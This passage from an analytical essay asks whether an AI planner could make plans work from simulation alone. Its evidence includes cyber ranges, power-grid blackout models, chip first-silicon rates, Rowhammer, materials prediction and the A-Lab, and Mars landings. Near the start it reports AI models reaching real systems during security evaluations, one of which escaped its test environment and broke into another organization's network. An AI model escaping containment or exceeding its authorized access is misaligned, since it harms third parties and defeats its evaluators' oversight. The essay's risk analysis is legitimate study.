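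Failed attempts also have different consequences in a range and on a live network. AISI can restore a range between runs, so an agent that succeeds three times in ten has about an 83% chance of at least one success in five tries. On a live network, the first failure may lead the owner to close the attacker's route. Industrial equipment is particularly sensitive, and Sabin notes that unexpected traffic can disrupt it even if an attack fails. This makes success easier for an attacker who wants any disruption at all, but one who needs a specific effect may lose the chance by causing the wrong disruption first.

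Range scores can also be too low. AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and it expected Mythos Preview to improve further with a larger budget. Results also depend on the software around a model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which only Claude Mythos completed a break-in. When Booz Allen added a cheap *harness*, a program that gives a model tools and organizes its work, the gap between the models closed. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models on their own materially understates the risk. Booz Allen benefits commercially from that conclusion, but AISI's results with larger budgets also suggest that a basic test setup misses some of what a model can do.

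Events outside the laboratory provide more direct evidence. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, AI models from four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) reached real systems while evaluators were testing their security skills. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. In a July case that Booz Allen describes as more serious, a model found previously unknown flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organization's working network.

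The July case shows that the skills AI agents display on ranges can carry over to a live network that nobody had replicated for them. It does not show that they can plan such a break-in offline, because the model could see the results of its actions throughout. The case also involved only a computer network, with no physical process. Martin adds that by late September, software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate, but officials had not observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks.

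There is less live evidence for industrial systems. Pogorelec describes an intrusion into the networks of several Mexican government organizations, which the industrial security company Dragos reported in May 2026. The attacker used commercial AI, mostly Claude, which identified a water-sector management system as a possible way to reach the industrial controls. Dragos found that the AI had reduced the time and expertise the attacker needed but had not created any new exploit, and there was no evidence that the attacker reached the controls.

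## Models of power grids and other infrastructure

An attacker who has taken over a controller still has to know what the equipment behind it will do. This is especially hard on a power grid, because thousands of machines with different owners affect one another, and nobody can build a second grid to practise on. Engineers have therefore planned grids by simulation for decades. They can often check their models against normal operation, but only a large disturbance shows how well the models work in the conditions an attacker would want to create.

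### Three kinds of grid model

A *generic network* is an invented grid that researchers use to compare methods. Its lines and power plants behave like real ones, but it doesn't represent any particular place.

A *planning model* of a real power grid combines a map of the network with equations for how power plants, automatic controls and customers' equipment react when something goes wrong. Much of the information comes from the companies that own the equipment. Planners use the model to check, for example, whether the grid would survive the loss of any one line or power plant, a standard that engineers call the N-1 criterion. They choose the conditions to simulate, such as a summer afternoon with high demand, and these may differ from the grid's current state.

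A *live twin* is a digital twin of the grid that takes its starting conditions from sensors. Under the definition that the National Academies adopted, a digital twin must receive new data, be able to predict what its system will do, and inform useful decisions. A control-room model comes close to this if it takes in new measurements, alerts operators to upcoming problems, and then shows how the grid responded to their actions.

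The National Academies also found that established methods of validation and uncertainty estimation do not fully address the problems that digital twins raise. Engineers can validate an ordinary simulator for a fixed purpose and then use it for years, but with a digital twin, the physical system, the incoming data and the decisions all keep changing.

Live data also don't correct a large part of the model. Sensors can report the voltage at a power plant every few seconds, but they can't show the voltage at which the plant's protective equipment will disconnect it unless the voltage has already reached that level. A live twin can therefore have nearly perfect starting conditions and still be wrong about what happens next.

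### The western blackout of August 1996

On 10 August 1996, the grid of western North America broke into four parts, and about 7.5 million customers lost power. Afterwards, three engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration, a US government agency that runs much of the grid in the Northwest, tried to reproduce the event in the region's standard planning model. *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) describes the attempt.

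They set the model's starting conditions from control-room measurements of the grid taken shortly before the collapse, and entered the failures that had actually occurred. An attacker working only from simulation would have had to predict both the grid's state and the failures.

Even so, the simulated grid remained stable. On the real grid, power had swung back and forth between regions about once every four seconds, and the swings had grown until the grid split into separate parts. In the simulation, the swings died away and the voltage did not sag. The frequency of the alternating current dipped only 60% as far as it had in reality.

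Engineers describe such swings by their *damping ratio*, ζ. The size of each swing is the size of the one before it multiplied by

exp(−2πζ / √(1 − ζ²)).

The swings shrink if ζ is positive, stay the same size if it is zero, and grow if it is negative. In the recordings, ζ started near zero, fell to −2.66%, and reached −7.62% just before the grid broke up. At that value, each swing is 62% larger than the one before, so after five swings, or about 23 seconds, they are 11 times as large as at the start.

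The planning model had the wrong sign, so it predicted that the system would survive when it actually collapsed.

The engineers had to correct five parts of the model before it matched the recordings:

- The controls of a long-distance power link were too simple. The simulated link kept its power steady, but the real one had joined in the swings.
- The model left out an automatic system that raises generation after a loss, as simulations of this type usually do.
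- Large steam plants in the model raised their output soon after the frequency fell. Many real ones take minutes to respond.
- Several plants controlled their voltage differently from the model, and at one of them a human operator had stepped in.
- The model used a simple formula for customers' demand. On a Saturday in August, much of the real demand came from air conditioning and irrigation, which run on electric motors.

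After the first four corrections, the simulated swings still had more damping than the real ones. The engineers then replaced the formula for demand with a model of a mixture of motors and other equipment, and the simulated swings matched the real ones very closely. The table converts the swings' damping ratios into growth per swing.

| Stage | Recorded | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the swings | 3.8 seconds each, no growth | 4.0 seconds each, no growth |
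| After plants raised their output | 4.1 seconds each, 18% growth | 4.2 seconds each, 18% growth |
| Just before the break-up | 4.6 seconds each, 62% growth | 4.8 seconds each, 49% growth |

The recordings made this possible, because without them the engineers would have had no reason to doubt the stable result. Someone might have noticed that the model had no automatic generation control just by reading the program. But nothing in the program could have shown how the region's steam plants would behave that afternoon, or how many motors were running.

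The close match is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Kosterev and colleagues changed the demand in the model to improve the fit to this one event. The model was therefore calibrated to the event rather than validated against it. A different set of corrections might have fitted equally well and given different predictions for the next disturbance. Utilities adopted the changes only as an interim measure, and Kosterev and colleagues called for continued work on the models.

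Much of that work was measurement. According to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015), the body that coordinates the western grid began to require performance tests of power plants, updated every five years, and used the results in model validation. The tests have to be repeated because new plants and new kinds of demand keep changing the grid. Allen and Kosterev (2013), in *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation*, warn that models "drift" from the real system, and that several discrepancies too small to matter individually can add up to a serious one. NERC, the regulator of grid reliability in North America, cites another episode of swings on the western grid, in August 2000, as one example of why validation matters.

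An attacker who had stolen the 1996 planning model would have had the best existing description of that grid. But the model would have shown the grid surviving a series of failures that in fact brought it down, so the attacker would have discarded a plan that worked.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Sensors and computers have improved greatly since 1996, so a more recent test carries more weight. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, summarizes the findings of a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report in March 2026. The panel found many interacting causes. In outline, the voltage rose until protection systems disconnected power plants, which raised the voltage further. Continental Europe had never had a blackout of this kind, so engineers could not check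 their models against recordings of an earlier one there.

Each day, the Spanish grid operator uses simulation to calculate which power plants must run the next day to keep the voltage under control. According to Red Eléctrica (2025), the operator always assumes in these calculations that every plant will meet its legal obligations.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report on the Iberian blackout, says that several large conventional plants provided the required voltage support less than 75% of the time. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) adds that such mismatches had also happened in Spain before the blackout. A simulator with correct equations will still make wrong predictions if it assumes that plants follow the rules and they don't.

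Protective equipment caused a similar problem. Power Magazine reports that some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and that others disconnected without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. In a model with the official settings, they would have stayed connected.

The operator could not see small solar installations, such as those on the roofs of houses. In the half hour before the collapse, it saw an unexplained rise in demand. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) attributes most of this rise to small installations that had cut their output or disconnected, nearly 700 megawatts in all. Households that stop producing their own electricity look the same to the operator as households that use more. Enlit reports that the expert panel could not study these installations in depth, even with months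 to work and data from manufacturers.

Even a live twin could have shown an acceptable voltage while plants were disconnecting because theirs was too high, if it received only the operator's measurements. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) points out that protective devices often measure the voltage inside a plant or its local network, while operators usually monitor it on the main grid, where it can differ.

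Events may also have moved too fast for control-room tools to keep up. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry, says that these tools typically repeat their analysis every five or ten minutes, or when something triggers them. The final collapse took about 90 seconds. The chance of a scheduled analysis starting within any given 90 seconds is 30% on a five-minute schedule and 15% on a ten-minute one. Operators had also switched equipment by hand more than a hundred times that morning, and each change made the previous analysis a little less relevant.

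According to EPRI, the published reports do not specify which simulation tools the operator had, how they performed on the day, or which network configurations it had studied in advance. The simulations may have produced wrong results, or planners may never have simulated the relevant conditions. Red Eléctrica describes the blackout as a convergence of factors that went beyond the N-1 criterion. Even with an excellent model, a planner who checks one failure at a time will miss a collapse that needs several things to go wrong together.

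The operator and its critics disagree about whether anyone could have predicted the blackout. Red Eléctrica maintains that at noon that Monday, 33 minutes before the blackout, there were no signs from which to predict it. EPRI replies, in effect, that the Spanish grid had had trouble with high voltage for years. Both have an interest in the answer, since the operator was explaining its own conduct and two large electricity companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review. But they could both be right, because people can know that a grid has a weakness without being able to predict that it will fail at a particular time.

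Simulation was much more useful after the event. Red Eléctrica simulated the event again with plants that obeyed the voltage rules, and found that the grid would have lost only the plants that disconnected incorrectly. According to Power Magazine, the expert panel's simulations indicated that larger reserves for controlling voltage could have stopped the cascade. They also showed that more spinning machinery, which many people had proposed as the remedy, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

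These results are valuable, but nobody can compare them with measurements, because the alternatives they describe never happened. The operator's calculation also supports its own side of the dispute. The panel's recommendations included a standard procedure for saving a common grid model straight after a major event and a permanent system for sharing data. Without these, investigators had to reconstruct the state of the grid from many companies' records, and legal negotiations over data slowed them down.

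### What an outsider could know

The information that a grid model needs falls into four broad categories, and an outsider's access to them differs greatly.

| Category | What it covers | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The main network and the large plants on it | Largely public |
| Settings | How controls react and when protective devices disconnect | Equipment owners, and not always the grid operator |
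| Current state | What is running, what is under repair, voltages and flows | Mostly the operator, with some public market data |
| Responses | What staff and automatic schemes do in an emergency | Operators, with some of it unwritten |

Both blackouts depended largely on the second and fourth categories, which outsiders know least about. For the 1996 blackout, Kosterev and colleagues had to correct the model's controls, plant behaviour and demand, but not its map of the network.

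The Spanish government's inquiry into the blackout shows how closely companies guard such data. According to the government's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025), the committee asked 67 companies and other organizations for permission to publish what they had supplied. One agreed, three wanted to approve the text first, six asked for confidentiality, and the other 57 gave no express permission. The committee's members had a legal duty of confidentiality, and the published report gives details of specific facilities only where they were needed to explain the causes.

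Even with government backing, the committee had trouble getting the data it needed. Some measuring equipment had the wrong settings, some companies lacked instruments that could record in enough detail, and some information never arrived. When several companies shared a grid connection, the committee sometimes struggled to find out who represented them. An attacker who broke into one of these companies would get only part of the necessary data, and some of the rest might not exist in any file.

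Academic experts also needed private data. Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren, three engineering professors in Spain, analysed the blackout at the request of Endesa and Iberdrola, using unpublished data from both companies. In a later presentation, Rouco wrote that their report "could not have been prepared using public information". They were explaining a past blackout, which is easier than predicting a future one.

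EPRI had measurements from 74 points on the Spanish grid, data from power plants, and recordings of phone calls between control rooms. It still could not determine what had happened at many of the devices that disconnected first, because high-resolution measurements were missing and some of the other evidence conflicted.

An outsider can fill gaps with typical values, and an AI system that has read the engineering literature could probably choose sensible ones. But the more settings the outsider has to guess, the more the model resembles a generic network laid out on a real map. Guessing settings from the rules is also unreliable, since the 2025 findings showed that many real settings didn't match the rules.

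A stolen copy of an operator's model could supply far more than public sources, and would come closest to meeting the first premise of the strong form, that the planner can build a good enough simulator from available information. But the copy would also contain the operator's mistakes. Operators' models showed the grid staying stable in 1996 when they should have shown it collapsing, and in 2025 they assumed that power plants always obeyed the rules. The owner can find such mistakes by testing plants or by waiting for a disturbance and comparing it with the model, but an attacker who works by simulation alone can't do either.

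Models of water, gas and transport networks have the same difficulty with settings, current state and staff responses. Power grids may be easier to model than these networks, because operators record them continuously and investigators publish long reports on major failures.

### What a coarse model can and cannot predict

A model can be useful without being perfect. Albustami and Taha built an artificial network with 2,000 connection points that does not represent Spain or Portugal, and it reproduced the same kind of runaway rise in voltage. The general mechanism evidently doesn't depend on the details of the Iberian grid, so someone could study it without them.

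Their network is better evidence that a coarse model can reproduce a known mechanism than that it can reveal an unknown one. They had the expert panel's explanation before they set up the Iberian case. They also checked their method against more detailed simulations, not measurements from a real grid. Still, they note that engineers knew the individual factors long before 2025, and a thorough enough search of a generic network might have combined them.

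Planners routinely use imperfect models. Kosterev and colleagues wanted to capture the mechanism behind the 1996 recordings and the forces driving it, without matching every fluctuation, so that engineers could choose the right reinforcements. The Bonneville Power Administration then strengthened its grid based on the results.

But planners can use a rough answer in ways that an attacker can't. If a model suggests that a region has too little control over its voltage, planners can add equipment that helps in a wide range of situations, and if the model was too pessimistic, they have wasted some money. EPRI notes that modern grid operators can also repeat the previous day's analysis four hours ahead and again closer to the time, as forecasts improve. Their daily success with simulation therefore depends partly on safety margins and partly on fresh measurements, and a plan that has to work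 the first time without new data has neither.

EPRI describes two evenings in the week before the Iberian blackout when the voltage changed very quickly. The grid as a whole survived both, although on the first evening the voltage rose above the permitted limit and protective equipment disconnected some users. A coarse model that identified poor voltage control as a weakness would have been right on those two days and on the day of the blackout, but it could not have predicted which of the three would end in a blackout.

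Suppose a grid with a known weakness is fragile enough to collapse during 5% of hours. An attack at an hour fixed in advance would fail 19 times out of 20, even if the attacker understood the weakness perfectly. An attacker might instead wait for a fragile hour, but recognizing one would require live readings of the grid's state, most of which stay inside control rooms.

On the first premise, public information is probably enough to build a simulator that shows how grids of a certain type can fail, but probably not one that predicts whether a particular grid will fail at a particular time. The coarser simulator gives less support to the third premise, that the plan works outside the simulator. An attacker might find a plan with so much margin that the missing details don't matter, but engineers apply the N-1 criterion so that single failures don't bring a grid down. For combinations of failures,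 the details that outsiders lack can decide the outcome, as they did in 1996.

The more modest claim, that simulation can reduce the options to a few candidates for live trials, is more plausible. But a grid is poorly suited to repeated attempts. Operators record disturbances, the expert panel wants them to investigate every unexpected disconnection of a power plant, and a visible failure gives them a reason to change the settings that the next attempt depends on.

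## Chip and materials design by computation

Chip designers and materials scientists eventually make what they simulate, whereas nobody can build a second power grid to check a model against. Their records therefore show how often a design that works in simulation also works when first built. Chip designers have close to ideal conditions for simulation, because they chose every part of the design and the factory gives them models of its transistors. Materials scientists know the equation that governs their subject but can solve it only approximately.

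### How chip designers check a design

A modern chip contains billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and designers simulate them at several levels of detail. Logic simulators treat every signal as either 0 or 1 and show whether the chip computes the right answers. Timing analysis adds the delay before each signal arrives. The most detailed simulators calculate the voltages and currents in individual transistors. They are too slow for a whole chip, so engineers run them on small circuits and use the resulting delays in the timing analysis.

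*Sign-off* is the last round of checks before a team sends a chip design to the factory. Kahng (2015), in *New Game, New Goal Posts*, says sign-off follows months of layout work, several hundred final fixes by hand, and a check of the full chip that takes several days.

Each level of simulation leaves something out. Timing analysis usually assumes that only one input of a logic gate changes at a time. Kahng simulated a gate in detail and found that when two inputs change together, the delay can fall to less than half the usual figure, so a signal might arrive too early. Engineers can find this kind of error without testing a physical chip, because a more detailed simulator includes what the simpler one omits.

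Even the most detailed simulator depends on measurements. Its model of a transistor is a set of equations with many adjustable numbers, which engineers fit to transistors the factory has already made. According to *2.1 MOSFET Model Extraction*, part of the documentation for the openly available GF180MCU design kit, engineers measured transistors of many widths and lengths at −40, 25 and 125 °C. They fitted the model to those measurements, then shifted it to match the factory's nominal specification. The model therefore describes the transistor the factory aims to make, with an allowance for manufacturing variation.

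Kahng describes four versions of the model for a new manufacturing process. The first is based on sparse data from research silicon, and the second on early test structures. Design companies have made their own test chips by the third, and the fourth comes when the process is ready for volume production. The whole sequence used to take about 18 months, and competition was pushing it towards 12. Engineers cover the remaining uncertainty with safety margins, which Kahng says are meant to "model what cannot be modeled". Margins make chips slower or more expensive, so companies keep trying to shrink them.

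Anyone who downloads a finished design kit benefits from all those test chips without making one. This still counts as simulation alone because the measurements already exist, but they cover only the conditions under which they were taken. Wang, Gzamouranis and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Assisted Compact-Model Extraction for SKY130 CMOS at 77 K*, worked on transistors at 77 kelvin (−196 °C) for electronics that sit next to very cold detectors. Engineers have to recalibrate a room-temperature model before using it at 77 kelvin, and just scaling it for temperature doesn't reproduce the measurements.

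The team started from a model that other researchers had fitted to 18 transistors at this temperature. For each transistor, they ran 10,000 simulations with different settings, then trained a neural network to imitate the simulator and used it to look for better settings. With 43 adjustable settings, the average error in the predicted current fell from 27.5% to 20.4%, but the fit became noticeably worse for 38 of the 175 curves they scored. Different settings also gave similar curves, so the best-fitting settings may not describe the real physics.

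Most of the improvement came from the large batch of ordinary simulations, which anyone with enough computing power could run. But the team needed the cold measurements to choose the best simulation, and they judged the final models on the same measurements. The 20.4% error is therefore the error on the data used for calibration, and the error for a transistor of another size might be larger.

### How often the first chip works

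A project achieves *first-silicon success* if the first manufactured version of the chip can go into production. Otherwise the team corrects the design and pays for another manufacturing run, called a respin. Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, has tracked the success rate for years in a survey with the Wilson Research Group.

For two decades, about 30% of chip projects achieved first-silicon success. The share was 24% in Siemens EDA's *Part 12* (2023), a report on the 2022 survey, and 14% in its *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024). In the newest edition, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens EDA, 2026), 5% of respondents who worked on chips of this kind reported first-silicon success.

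The 5% figure represents only about 16 people, since 320 participants worked on such chips, according to the executive findings of Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Participation was particularly strong from projects on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the most complex chips. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* adds that the survey changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so some of the fall from 24% to 14% may reflect a change in who answered. The fall from 14% to 5% is a fairer comparison. The company sells tools for finding design errors, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but even at the old rate of 30%, most first attempts failed.

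Most of the reported causes have little to do with transistor physics. Errors in the chip's logic were the leading cause in 2022 and 2024 and remained a major one in 2026. A logical simulator copies the logic exactly, so in principle it could have exposed many of these errors before manufacture. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* quotes the head of a verification company, who says that on project after project his staff find errors in the first two or three weeks because the designers ran out of time. An AI system that runs and examines far more simulations than people do might catch many of these errors, which favours the strong form of the claim.

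Even a perfect search would miss some errors. An executive at Synopsys, another maker of design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that 70% of respins in the 2024 survey came from design errors due to changes in the specification. If the specification is wrong, a chip can pass every test and still do the wrong thing. Analog circuits, which work with continuous voltages instead of zeros and ones, also cause respins. In the 2022 survey, nearly half of the designs with fewer than a million logic gates needed one because of them.

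Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a product can fail under real workloads because of the way its hardware, software and power management interact, even when each block of the chip is correct and the software starts up on an emulated version. Siemens EDA warns against blaming the recent decline on any one cause, since many things about chips changed at once.

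As with the robot results, the 5% doesn't apply directly to exploits, which may need only one thing to go wrong. Semiconductor Engineering also reports that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, so they may accept a risk on the first run that they would otherwise remove. The figure is more relevant to long plans in which many parts have to work together. Chip designers have the complete design, calibrated models and months for checking, and they still rarely get every part right the first time.

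### An effect below the abstraction

A computer's main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in its own cell. In a logical simulation, using one cell leaves the others unchanged, but in a real chip the cells are packed so closely that activity in some can disturb the charge in others and change a bit that no program wrote to. Engineers call this effect *Rowhammer*.

A purely logical simulation can't show Rowhammer however long it runs, because it doesn't model how the charge in one memory cell affects the charge in the next. Emulation doesn't help either, because it relies on memory behaving as specified. A program can therefore pass every emulated test and still go wrong on real hardware.

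Researchers tested real chips to find out how widespread the effect was. In *Retrospective*, Mutlu (2023) recalls that his group had been studying since 2010 how memory fails as its cells shrink. The group knew that reading data disturbed neighbouring cells in flash memory, the kind in memory cards, and wanted to know how common this was in main memory. Some people in the industry already knew of the problem, but nobody had published a thorough analysis. The group built memory-testing equipment and began experiments in the summer of 2012. According to *RowHammer* (2016), a summary of the results, 110 of the 129 memory modules tested had such errors, and the oldest affected module dated from 2010.

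The idea for the experiment came partly from an analogy with flash memory, and an AI system that had read the literature could have drawn the same analogy without a laboratory. But the analogy could only suggest that the effect might exist, not show that most modules on the market had it. Even the manufacturers, who know their own chips best, later misjudged whether their memory was vulnerable. Mutlu writes that they described a newer generation as free of Rowhammer, and that his group's tests in 2020 proved them wrong.

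Physicists can simulate individual memory cells in enough detail to include read disturbance. *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance* (Luo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2025) compared such simulations with tests on real chips and found that the two disagreed. It suggested that either the simulations missed an important mechanism or the usual methods for working out a chip's internal layout were unreliable. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) presents new simulations that match the chips. The match depended on modelling details such as the number and arrangement of tiny defects in the silicon that trap electric charge.

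This is a good result for simulation, but it came more than ten years after the first large set of tests, and the researchers knew what the simulations had to reproduce. In 2024, the best physical models available got some basic features of the effect wrong. A more detailed simulator helps only if its users know which details matter, and Rowhammer researchers learned that by testing real chips.

### Calculating the energy of a material

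Materials scientists start from a stronger position in one respect. The behaviour of a solid follows from the behaviour of its electrons, and the Schrödinger equation describes that very accurately. The trouble is that every electron affects every other one. To describe N electrons on a grid with K points in each direction, a computer has to store about

K³ᴺ

numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. With only ten grid points in each direction, that makes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

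*Density functional theory* (DFT) avoids this by working with the electron density, the average number of electrons around each point. Describing the density takes only K³ numbers, or a thousand in this example, however many electrons there are. In principle, the density determines the material's lowest possible energy exactly. But nobody has a usable exact formula for the part of the energy that comes from the electrons' effects on one another, so physicists approximate it.

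The approximation matters more for some properties than for others. DFT usually predicts the distances between atoms to within a few per cent. It is much less accurate for the *band gap*, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, which determines the colour of an LED, for example. The simplest approximation often gives half the true band gap or less. More elaborate methods do far better but can still be wrong by about 10% for some simple crystals.

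Faster computers don't remove these errors, because the computer is solving an approximate equation. They do let physicists use better approximations, but these take much longer to compute. The time for an ordinary DFT calculation grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so a calculation that takes one minute for 100 electrons takes about 17 hours for 1,000. If the time for a more accurate method grows with the fourth power, ten times as many electrons take 10,000 times as long.

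A *machine-learned potential* is a neural network that predicts the energy of a group of atoms, and the forces on them, directly from their positions. Researchers train it on DFT calculations for many arrangements of atoms. It is far faster than DFT, so it can handle many more atoms or candidate materials. But it normally reproduces DFT's errors and adds its own, particularly for arrangements unlike those in its training data.

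### Why a stable material may be impossible to make

To predict whether a compound is stable, researchers compare its energy with that of its competitors:

ΔE = E(compound) − E(best competing mixture)

The competing mixture contains the same atoms arranged as other substances, and the "best" mixture is the one with the lowest energy. If ΔE is negative, the compound has no tendency to break down into those substances, at least at absolute zero, where these calculations normally apply. ΔE is often a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either can change its sign.

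*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a DFT error involving oxides of lanthanum and manganese. DFT puts one well-known oxide 120 millielectronvolts per atom above its competitors in energy, which would make it highly unstable, but chemists have made it many times. When the team tried to make a related compound that DFT predicted to be stable, every attempt produced the well-known oxide instead. The new compound had probably looked stable only because the calculation had wrongly ruled out its main competitor. The error was at least twelve times the team's tolerance, since they accepted only targets that were stable or missed stability by less than 10 millielectronvolts per atom.

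Even a correct ΔE doesn't show how to make a material. Diamond has a higher energy than graphite under everyday conditions, yet it lasts because its atoms can't easily rearrange. For the same reason, atoms can get stuck in another arrangement and never reach the stable one. The outcome depends on the starting materials, the temperature and the heating time, none of which ΔE includes.

Researchers have consequently predicted far more materials than they have made. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, note that Google DeepMind's GNoME project predicted up to 2.2 million new stable crystals, while the main database of known inorganic crystals has about 200,000 entries. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI in this field, estimates that scientists had made only several hundred of the millions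 of structures AI had identified as stable. Nobody has tried to make most of these structures, so the estimate doesn't measure how often the predictions fail.

### The A-Lab

Szymanski and colleagues built the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, partly to close this gap. Its targets were compounds that calculations had shown to be stable or nearly so. For each one, a language model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes, and a second model chose the temperature. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then recorded how the product scattered X-rays, which reveals how the atoms are arranged. Software compared the X-ray pattern with the expected one. If less than half of the product was the target compound, another program used the results of the failed attempts to choose a new recipe.

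The original paper reported that the laboratory made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The corrected version reports 36 of 57, or 63%. Only 30% of the 353 recipes produced their target. Repeated attempts at the difficult targets lower that figure, so the first recipe for a typical target may have done somewhat better. Still, the laboratory made about six attempts per target, and it produced six of the 36 compounds only after learning from its failures, so it couldn't have made those six without live trials.

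Within this group of compounds, calculated stability did not predict which ones the lab could make. This is weaker evidence against DFT than it sounds, because the team had already excluded every compound that looked clearly unstable. Including those compounds in the comparison might have shown that the calculations were useful.

Of the 17 targets that the lab failed to make, one was predictably out of reach, because its competitors were more stable. The team sorted the other 16 by cause:

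| Cause | Targets |
|---|---|
| The reactions were too slow | 11 |
| An ingredient evaporated | 1 |
| The product melted and formed a glass instead of a crystal | 1 |
| The calculated stability was probably wrong | 3 |

Thirteen of the 16 failures therefore happened in the furnace, and the stability calculations for those targets may have been right. People then made two more of the targets by regrinding some of the failed products by hand and heating them to higher temperatures.

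### What the A-Lab had made

Leeman and colleagues examined all 43 compounds that the original paper had counted as successes, including two made with human help, and concluded that none was a new material. They argued that the A-Lab's software had misread the X-ray patterns in most cases, and that a few compounds were correctly identified but already known.

Much of the disagreement concerns *disorder*. In a predicted crystal, every element has its own fixed positions, but in real crystals two similar elements often share the same positions at random. Ordinary DFT calculations can't represent a position that is partly one element and partly another, so the databases list ordered versions. Leeman and colleagues found that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered materials that chemists already knew. X-rays can't always distinguish ordered from disordered versions, because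 two elements with similar numbers of electrons scatter them almost equally.

In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues conceded the point about novelty, explaining that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. On the other main point, they largely stood by their results. After checking the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and called four inconclusive. Reviewers checked this analysis.

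Both sides can be partly right, since the A-Lab team counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success. Whether that is reasonable depends on the purpose. Such a result shows that the robots can make roughly what was requested, but a planner who wanted the ordered crystal for a calculated property might get a disordered one with different properties.

The dispute also shows a weakness in how the laboratory checked its own work. The team gave the A-Lab no earlier experimental reports on the targets and simulated the expected X-ray patterns from the calculated structures. Those structures were ordered, so the patterns assumed order too. Leeman and colleagues argue that a good match with the target material isn't enough, and that a chemist must also ask whether known materials would explain the data equally well. An AI system that tests its plans against expectations from its own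 simulator could make the same mistake, even when it has a real sample to measure.

### How much a calculation can save

The calculations are still useful despite these problems. A laboratory working at the A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days would need about 1,800 years to try all 2.2 million of GNoME's predictions, so researchers have to select some, and calculation is a much better way to select them than chance.

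An invented example shows how much laboratory testing a calculation can save. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 candidate materials would make a good battery component. A laboratory that tested them in random order would find the first good one after about 909 tests on average. Now suppose that a calculation keeps 90% of the good candidates and 1% of the bad ones. That leaves about 109 candidates, nine of them good, and the laboratory needs only about 11 tests on average. The calculation eliminates almost 99% of the tests, but the first candidate tested from the shortened list still has only about an 8% chance of being good.

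Ranking the 109 would improve those odds, although the top candidate will probably be worse than it looks because of the optimizer's curse. For a random pick from the list to have a 90% chance of being good, the calculation would have to keep only about one bad material in 10,000 instead of one in 100. Better AI may well bring the rate down that far for some properties. But to be 95% confident that it had, the planner would need to run the calculation on about 30,000 candidates already known to be bad and see it reject all of them.

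## Plans that had to work the first time

A spacecraft gets only one landing, so its engineers have to decide beforehand whether it is ready, whereas a laboratory that makes the wrong material can move on to the next one on its list. Projects that get only one attempt are the closest thing to a public test of the fourth premise, that a planner can have good reason to expect success without trying the plan.

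### Landing on Mars

NASA's Curiosity rover landed on Mars in August 2012 by a method nobody had used before. A heat shield and a parachute slowed the spacecraft, and then a rocket-powered platform called the sky crane lowered the rover to the ground on cords. Curiosity had nearly twice the mass of the landers that carried the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity (NASA, 2013), so experience from those landings covered only part of what this one had to do.

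Nobody could rehearse the whole Mars landing on Earth, where gravity is more than twice as strong and the air is roughly a hundred times denser. Engineers prefer to test a system exactly as they will fly it, but *Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Verification and Validation* (Villar, Giovingo and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges that this isn't fully possible for a Mars landing.

Engineers tested the parts instead. JPL's *Landing System Drop Test* (2011), a video from the NASA laboratory that built Curiosity, describes a second rover built only for testing and a major test of the sky crane. A simulation then connected the parts. Way, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, says it covered the whole descent. Simulating the stages together matters because they affect one another. For example, a parachute that opens violently can shake the sensors that the next stage relies on.

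Curiosity landed safely, and the Perseverance rover did the same in 2021 using the same method. These landings show that a plan can work the first time without a full rehearsal. But engineers had tested the parts in live trials on real equipment, so neither landing relied on simulation alone. Two successes are also too few to estimate the odds reliably, since a method that worked only 22% of the time would still succeed twice in a row about 5% of the time.

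The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli lander in October 2016. Under the parachute, the lander moved so violently that a motion sensor reached its maximum reading. The software mishandled that reading and switched off the engines while the lander was still kilometres up. The lander hit the ground at about 150 metres a second. Astronomy Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks* lists four root causes that an independent inquiry identified. One was a parachute model that led the designers to expect much gentler motion than the lander experienced.

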